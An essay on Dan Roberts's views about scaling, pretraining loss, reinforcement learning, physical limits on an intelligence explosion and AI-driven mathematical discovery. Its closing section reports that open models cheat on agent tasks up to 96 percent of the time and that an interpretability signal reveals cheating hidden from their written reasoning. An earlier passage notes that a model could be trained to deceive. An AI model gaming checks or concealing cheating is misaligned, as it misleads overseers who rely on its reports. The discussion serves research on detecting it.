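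Models with similar pretraining loss can differ widely in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that loss differed little even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

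In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the gap for open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose 52 percent as fast as the scores of the best open-weight reasoning models. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 35 to 75 percent, and Ivanov isn't sure it applies to the leading companies' models. If it does, roughly half of recent progress would not show up in the loss.

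Conversely, OpenAI's loss dropped sharply in 2026 with no matching break in two broad measures of capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR, which is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) also gives a mathematical reason for caution. It shows that the model with the lower loss isn't always the more accurate one, because loss also depends on the model's confidence. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 60 percent on every yes-or-no question. It gets them all right, with a loss of 0.51. Another model gives the right answer a probability of 99 percent on nine questions out of ten and 40 percent on the tenth. It gets one question in ten wrong, but its loss is only 0.10.

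Still, loss is a useful guide. Raschka finds it fascinating how well it matches people's impression of real-world performance. Kaplan, now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, replied to Pachocki with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But there seems to be no law that connects loss to particular abilities. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

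### Learning mechanics

Roberts's position became less contrarian in 2026. That April, Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and twelve co-authors argued in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is already emerging, and proposed calling it *learning mechanics*. The paper grew out of a week-long retreat in the Berkshires, where the group filled whiteboards with advice for young researchers. They later decided that each piece of advice was supported by enough successes to count as evidence for such a theory.

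In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that supported the work, Simon and Kunin discussed five lines of evidence:

- Researchers can solve some simplified cases exactly.
- Limits such as infinite width reveal how real networks behave.
- Simple equations capture large-scale statistics, as scaling laws do.
- Researchers can separate the effects of training settings such as the learning rate.
- Different networks and tasks show some of the same behaviour.

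Much of this is close to Roberts's programme. For the training settings, though, Simon's main example is Yang's method of tuning a small model and copying the settings to a large one. Simon compares it to testing a scale model of a bridge, which is informative only if the engineer knows how stresses change with size. He also counts a company's measurements of how the best learning rate changes with model size as an early form of theory, and theorists can often explain the measured exponent afterwards.

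Simon and Kunin leave another part of the work to *mechanistic interpretability*, whose researchers look inside a trained network for the parts that carry out particular computations and try to interpret them. Simon calls this field the biology of deep learning and learning mechanics the physics. Learning mechanics is more mathematical and deals with the training process, but it is further from what a model is thinking. In his analogy, explaining thought from quantum physics alone would be very hard, but explaining why neurons fire would be impossible without atomic physics.

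This division makes Roberts's claim narrower and so more plausible. Even a complete science of training, one that could predict how a run will go and which settings it needs, might not explain why a model gave a particular answer. Roberts hoped for more than that in 2024, when he spoke of "really understanding how these systems work and behave".

### Loss and safety

Kunin thinks a theory of training would also make AI safer, because engineers design the training process directly and the resulting model only indirectly. That may be true, but a law of average loss contributes little to safety by itself. Suppose the probability a model assigns to the right token drops from 99 percent to 1 percent at one token in a million. The model's average loss rises by less than five millionths, which is too little to notice next to a yearly change of 0.156. But that token matters more than all the others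 if it determines whether an agent deletes a company's files.

A low loss also means that a model predicts text well, whoever wrote it. Learning to continue a swindler's letter convincingly lowers the loss, just as learning to continue an honest letter does. As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which companies teach models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Two companies could train copies of the same pretrained model, one to be honest and the other to deceive, and both copies would have the same recorded pretraining loss.

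Pachocki's proposal allows for some of this. As Kaplan describes it, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. In Lorica's summary, Kaplan replies that a limit on pretraining would give companies an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. Under such a scheme, loss could help decide when a company has to stop and check a model, but the check would need other methods, including mechanistic interpretability.

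## Scale, reinforcement learning and AI as a scientist

Companies have lowered the loss by spending more and more on training, which they can't do forever. In the 2024 interview with Sequoia Capital, Roberts expected scaling to end within five years but was vague about how. He said it might end in a utopia where money no longer matters, in another "AI winter", when interest and funding fall sharply, or in the discovery that the field needs many new ideas. He added that everything people say about the future of AI turns out to be wrong, usually soon after they say it.

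The best-known case for scale is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Roberts summed it up as the view that scaling always beats clever ideas. He thinks scale and ideas work together. Researchers in the 1980s and 1990s had interesting ideas but lacked the computers to explore them. The transformer was a good idea partly because it suited graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips of its day, which made scaling practical. When progress stalls, people turn to ideas, and once an idea opens up something new to scale, results come quickly and only scale seems to matter.

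He did think some gaps need new ideas. A toddler starts speaking in sentences after hearing far fewer words than the trillions of tokens in a language model's training data, and Roberts doubted that size alone would make models that efficient. However, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the fundamental ideas are already in place.

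### Running out of money, then out of physics

In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay from before the interview, Roberts estimated how many rounds of scaling are left. A supercomputer that could train a leading model then cost about $100 million. If each generation costs ten times as much as the last, the next would cost $1 billion and the one after that $10 billion, which a few big companies could pay. He estimated that the United States could spend at most $100 billion to $1 trillion. The world produces about $100 trillion a year. That left two or three generations without government money, and five if all of humanity paid for nothing else.

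In his 2025 talk, Roberts joked that OpenAI's plan was to raise $500 billion, buy land in Abilene, Texas, fill buildings with computers, and use the revenue to put up more buildings. That sum is already within the range he had given as the limit for the whole country. It shows how much investors will spend if they expect to get their money back, though it doesn't refute his estimate, which was for a single model. Besides money, local opposition is a near-term limit. The notes to Turck's *The MAD Podcast* for October 2026 mention $50 billion of stalled data centre projects, many of them blocked by local communities. His five years run until 2029, and OpenAI's loss figures for 2026 show no sign of an early end.

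After the economic limits, the essay covers technical ones. Silicon transistors can shrink by only about another factor of four before heat causes errors. Bigger clusters put chips farther apart, and signals between them can't travel faster than light.

The last limit is gravity. A mass M becomes a black hole if it fits inside a sphere of radius

R = 2GM/c²

where G is the gravitational constant and c the speed of light. If someone piles up N identical servers, their mass grows in proportion to N, but the radius of the pile grows only as the cube root of N. So a big enough pile always collapses. Roberts's example is an Nvidia server with eight GPUs, which weighs 130 kilograms and takes up 0.15 cubic metres. With these numbers, the formula gives about 2 × 10³⁶ servers, which agrees with his figure of roughly 10³⁷ GPUs. The pile would weigh as much as 150 million Suns. OpenAI trained GPT-4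 on about 10⁴ GPUs.

Roberts applies this argument to the idea of an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still. He argues that people who fear an all-powerful AI consider what is logically possible when they should consider what is physically possible. AI runs on physical machines, so the cycle has to stop somewhere, and physical limits can rule out the most extreme risks.

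That is true, but it offers very little comfort, because gravity would stop an intelligence explosion only long after the entire Earth had been used up. Turning the planet into such servers would yield about 4 × 10²³ GPUs, which is about 4 × 10¹⁹ times as many as GPT-4 needed but still tens of trillions of times too few to make a black hole.

Roberts concedes that he doesn't know whether physics would stop an AI from using the internet to create artificial life, or from simulating a person perfectly and torturing the simulation. Both are on his list of feared powers. He also points out that people do science without GPUs, so a limit on computing may not limit AI much in practice. Limits that AI would reach sooner, such as money and electricity, seem far more relevant to risk. He estimates that a million of these servers would need as much power as New York City at its summer peak.

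### The cherry and the cake

A year after the interview, OpenAI had found that it could also scale test-time compute, which lets a model think for longer. In *九年內實現AGI?*, the Chinese translation of the 2025 talk, Roberts starts with two graphs of the reasoning model o1's score on a mathematics benchmark. In one, the score rises with the computing power used for training, which was familiar. In the other, it rises with test-time compute. OpenAI staff were excited enough to print this on T-shirts.

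His example came from o3, a stronger reasoning model that OpenAI had released the month before. Someone gave it a picture of a problem in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles. The picture included a Feynman diagram, a drawing that represents part of a calculation. The model zoomed in, worked on the problem for about a minute and got it right. A colleague had asked Roberts to check the answer before publication. This took him about three hours, even though the calculation was in four textbooks he owned, because he had to trace every step and check every minus sign.

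The training behind this is reinforcement learning, and Roberts's main message was that OpenAI wanted to do much more of it. In his sketch, which he said was only schematic, GPT-4o used computing power for pretraining alone, o1 added some reinforcement learning, and o3 added a bit more. The sketch had reinforcement learning eventually using most of the computing power.

He presented this as a contrarian view and contrasted it with a 2019 slide by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, which showed learning by prediction as a large cake and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top. Roberts wanted to keep the cake the same size and make the cherry big enough to crush it.

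LeCun had a good reason to compare reinforcement learning to a small cherry on a cake. In pretraining, a model gets a correction at every token. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right. It also learns nothing from a problem that it never solves. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries on average, it has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in a hundred tries. If it solves the problem once in a billion tries, a hundred tries will almost certainly produce no successes. Even large-scale reinforcement learning therefore still needs pretraining, which gets the model to the point where it sometimes succeeds.

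Roberts's call for more scale in the 2025 talk fits what he said in 2024 rather well, even though he had joined OpenAI to work on ideas beyond scaling. The idea was to train models to think, and this created a new quantity to scale. It also created new work for his science of scaling, because OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss covered only pretraining. He said the field now had to rethink what scaling means.

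### Einstein's eight years

Roberts then asked what it would take to get from textbook calculations to discoveries. He imagined going back to 1907, when Albert Einstein was about to start work on general relativity, his theory of gravity, and giving him a final exam question on it. GPT-4.5 had written the question, which was about black holes, but couldn't answer it, while o3 could. Einstein would have needed eight years, because he would have had to discover the theory first.

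To forecast when a model could discover general relativity, Roberts used a graph of AI time horizons, the length of task that a system completes half the time. The horizon was then about an hour and had been doubling every seven months. At that rate, reaching eight years, or about 70,000 hours, would take about 16 doublings (2¹⁶ is 65,536), or a little over nine years. Sequoia Capital called the video *9 Years to AGI?*, but the milestone Roberts gave was the discovery of general relativity. He again warned that predictions about AI are always wrong.

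So far this forecast looks too slow. His trend line would have put the horizon at about six hours by November 2026, but METR, which measures these horizons, reported that month that public models had reached up to 27 hours and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months. His calculation also needs a correction, because METR counts hours of skilled work and Einstein didn't work around the clock. At 2,000 working hours a year, eight years is 16,000 hours.

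| Starting point | Doubling time | 70,000 hours | 16,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, May 2025 | 7 months | autumn 2034 | summer 2033 |
| 27 hours, November 2026 | 3.6 months | spring 2030 | late summer 2029 |
| 27 hours, November 2026 | 7 months | summer 2033 | spring 2032 |

The new figures bring Roberts's date forward by about four years, but most of that difference disappears if the doubling time goes back to seven months. Even the shorter target is about 600 times longer than the longest horizon METR has measured. Nobody has eight-year tasks to test models on, or people who could be timed doing them.

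METR's tasks also mostly involve software, and the 27-hour figure is for tasks whose answers can be checked. Failing half the time on those isn't so bad, since one can run the model again and keep the answer that passes. Someone working on gravity in 1907 had no known answer to check against.

I think a more serious problem is that an exam question about black holes in general relativity makes sense only to someone who already has the theory. Einstein had to work out what the theory should be, starting from puzzles about falling lifts. Roberts came close to this objection when he discussed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's point that today's models resemble savants who know an enormous amount but don't make discoveries. Roberts suggested that people may be asking models the wrong kind of question, and that in research, finding the question often matters more than answering it. He also wondered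 whether models had trained on too many competition problems, but then said that what would really happen was more scaling.

### Mathematics before physics

In 2024 Roberts predicted that mathematics would be easier for AI than physics. His argument starts with games, where a program can look ahead and learn which moves are good because there are clear winners and losers. Some mathematics is similar, since a proof is a series of steps that either works or doesn't, and nobody has to run an experiment. Biology is at the other extreme, because a self-sufficient AI biologist would need robots or people to do its laboratory work.

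Physics lies in between. Roberts said that trained physicists can often solve a model once they have set it up correctly. The harder part is deciding which model to study and whether it captures what they care about. He couldn't picture a language model taking the question "What is quantum gravity?" and just starting to produce text. The data for learning that skill might be conversations at a blackboard, emails and scratch work.

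Much of this depends on *verifiable rewards*, which a computer can work out by checking an answer. The strictest check in mathematics is a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean so that a program can verify every step. Carina Hong, the founder of Axiom Math, argued for this approach on *The MAD Podcast with Matt Turck* in February 2026. Her company's AxiomProver had scored 12 out of 12 on the 2025 Putnam, a very hard competition for undergraduates.

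OpenAI took the other route. Its team of three reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad using general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks, without formal tools, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. The model answered that it couldn't solve the sixth problem. If models can learn from tasks without a perfect checker, the gap between mathematics and physics should be smaller than Roberts's comparison with games suggests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, discussed extending reinforcement learning to such tasks, and to longer ones, in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*.

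The topics of Roberts's June 2026 appearance on Turck's show included formal and informal proof, verifiable rewards and *The Bitter Lesson*. The month before, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives almost 2n. Erdős knew of arrangements that give slightly more, but he conjectured that the maximum grows more slowly than n to the power 1 + ε for every positive ε. The model showed that for some fixed positive ε, there are arrangements that exceed this bound.

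Most mathematicians had expected Erdős to be right. At the start of the interview, as *AI 行业热点* (2026) transcribes it, the guest says that ChatGPT was able to "assume it was false", apparently referring to this conjecture. He says that going against the prevailing view in this way takes strong conviction because the calculation is so long. He was thrilled that models might help answer fundamental questions in science, or even lead the work.

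An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026. The hypothesis, a statement about the pattern of the prime numbers, had been open since 1859. About two and a half years earlier, in 2024, Pat Grady had mentioned such a proof to Roberts as the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown's favourite example of what test-time compute might one day do.

This result fits Roberts's order of subjects but seems to conflict with his forecast. Mathematicians have put far more than eight years of work into the Riemann hypothesis, while the measured time horizon is still about a day of non-stop work. The likely reason is that a time horizon measures how reliably a model does tasks of a given length, whereas a discovery needs only one successful attempt. Great discoveries could therefore come well before the horizon reaches eight years, at least where people can recognise a correct answer.

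OpenAI's results of October 2026 also included work in quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. When asked in 2024 for a physics counterpart to the Riemann hypothesis, Roberts named the Yang–Mills mass gap, a million-dollar prize problem about the mathematics underlying the same theory. But physicists settled on quantum chromodynamics in the 1970s, so working within it doesn't involve choosing a theory, which is the part Roberts expected to be hard.

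Mathematics has a similar difficulty. Web Directions' *Grant Sanderson*, a summary of an interview with the maker of popular mathematics videos, proposes that the next test for AI should be coming up with fruitful conjectures. It ranks new definitions that unify fields or start new ones above that. General relativity belongs in this top tier, but the unit distance result and the Riemann proof do not, because people had posed both problems long before.

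### Automated research and the question of risk

In 2024 Roberts described a feeling close to dread among theoretical physicists. The worry was that if AI would soon solve their problems anyway, the quickest way to an answer might be to stop doing physics and work on AI. He wasn't sure how seriously anyone took this.

The same may be true of AI research. In notes on an interview with Pachocki, Chiang writes that OpenAI's targets are a system at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI has said that it met the first target. The investor Nathan Benaich told Turck that Anthropic's model Claude now leads 26 percent of the company's research and development on models, up from under 1 percent in February. Benaich thinks the obstacle is "research taste", the ability to pick the right problem. Roberts said much the same about physics.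 Another of Turck's guests, Diogo Almeida of the AI company TypeSafe, doubts that AI is on the way to improving itself at all.

Roberts also discussed automated research in his June interview, but his earlier remarks point to something more modest. In 2024 he hoped that AI would help explain neural networks, and specified that he meant tools, not "individual intelligences" running on their own, which sound a lot like automated AI researchers. The black holes essay likewise ends with the hope for a tool for scientific reasoning, and calls for weighing the costs and benefits of AI like those of any other revolutionary technology.

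He has said little else about risk. In 2024 Sonya Huang asked him whether AI needed its own Manhattan Project at the national or international level, and he replied that perhaps OpenAI could do the job without the public sector. He made no argument about alignment or regulation in that interview or in the 2025 talk.

This gap matters because the training he wants to scale has a known problem: reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the check, including a trick that only looks like a solution. Eric Ho, who runs the interpretability company Goodfire, told Turck in October 2026 that leading open models cheat on agent tasks up to 96 percent of the time, and that reinforcement learning had turned a familiar problem into a crisis. Goodfire found a signal inside the models that reveals cheating, including some that their written reasoning doesn't show, and checks like this matter more as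 reinforcement learning is scaled up.
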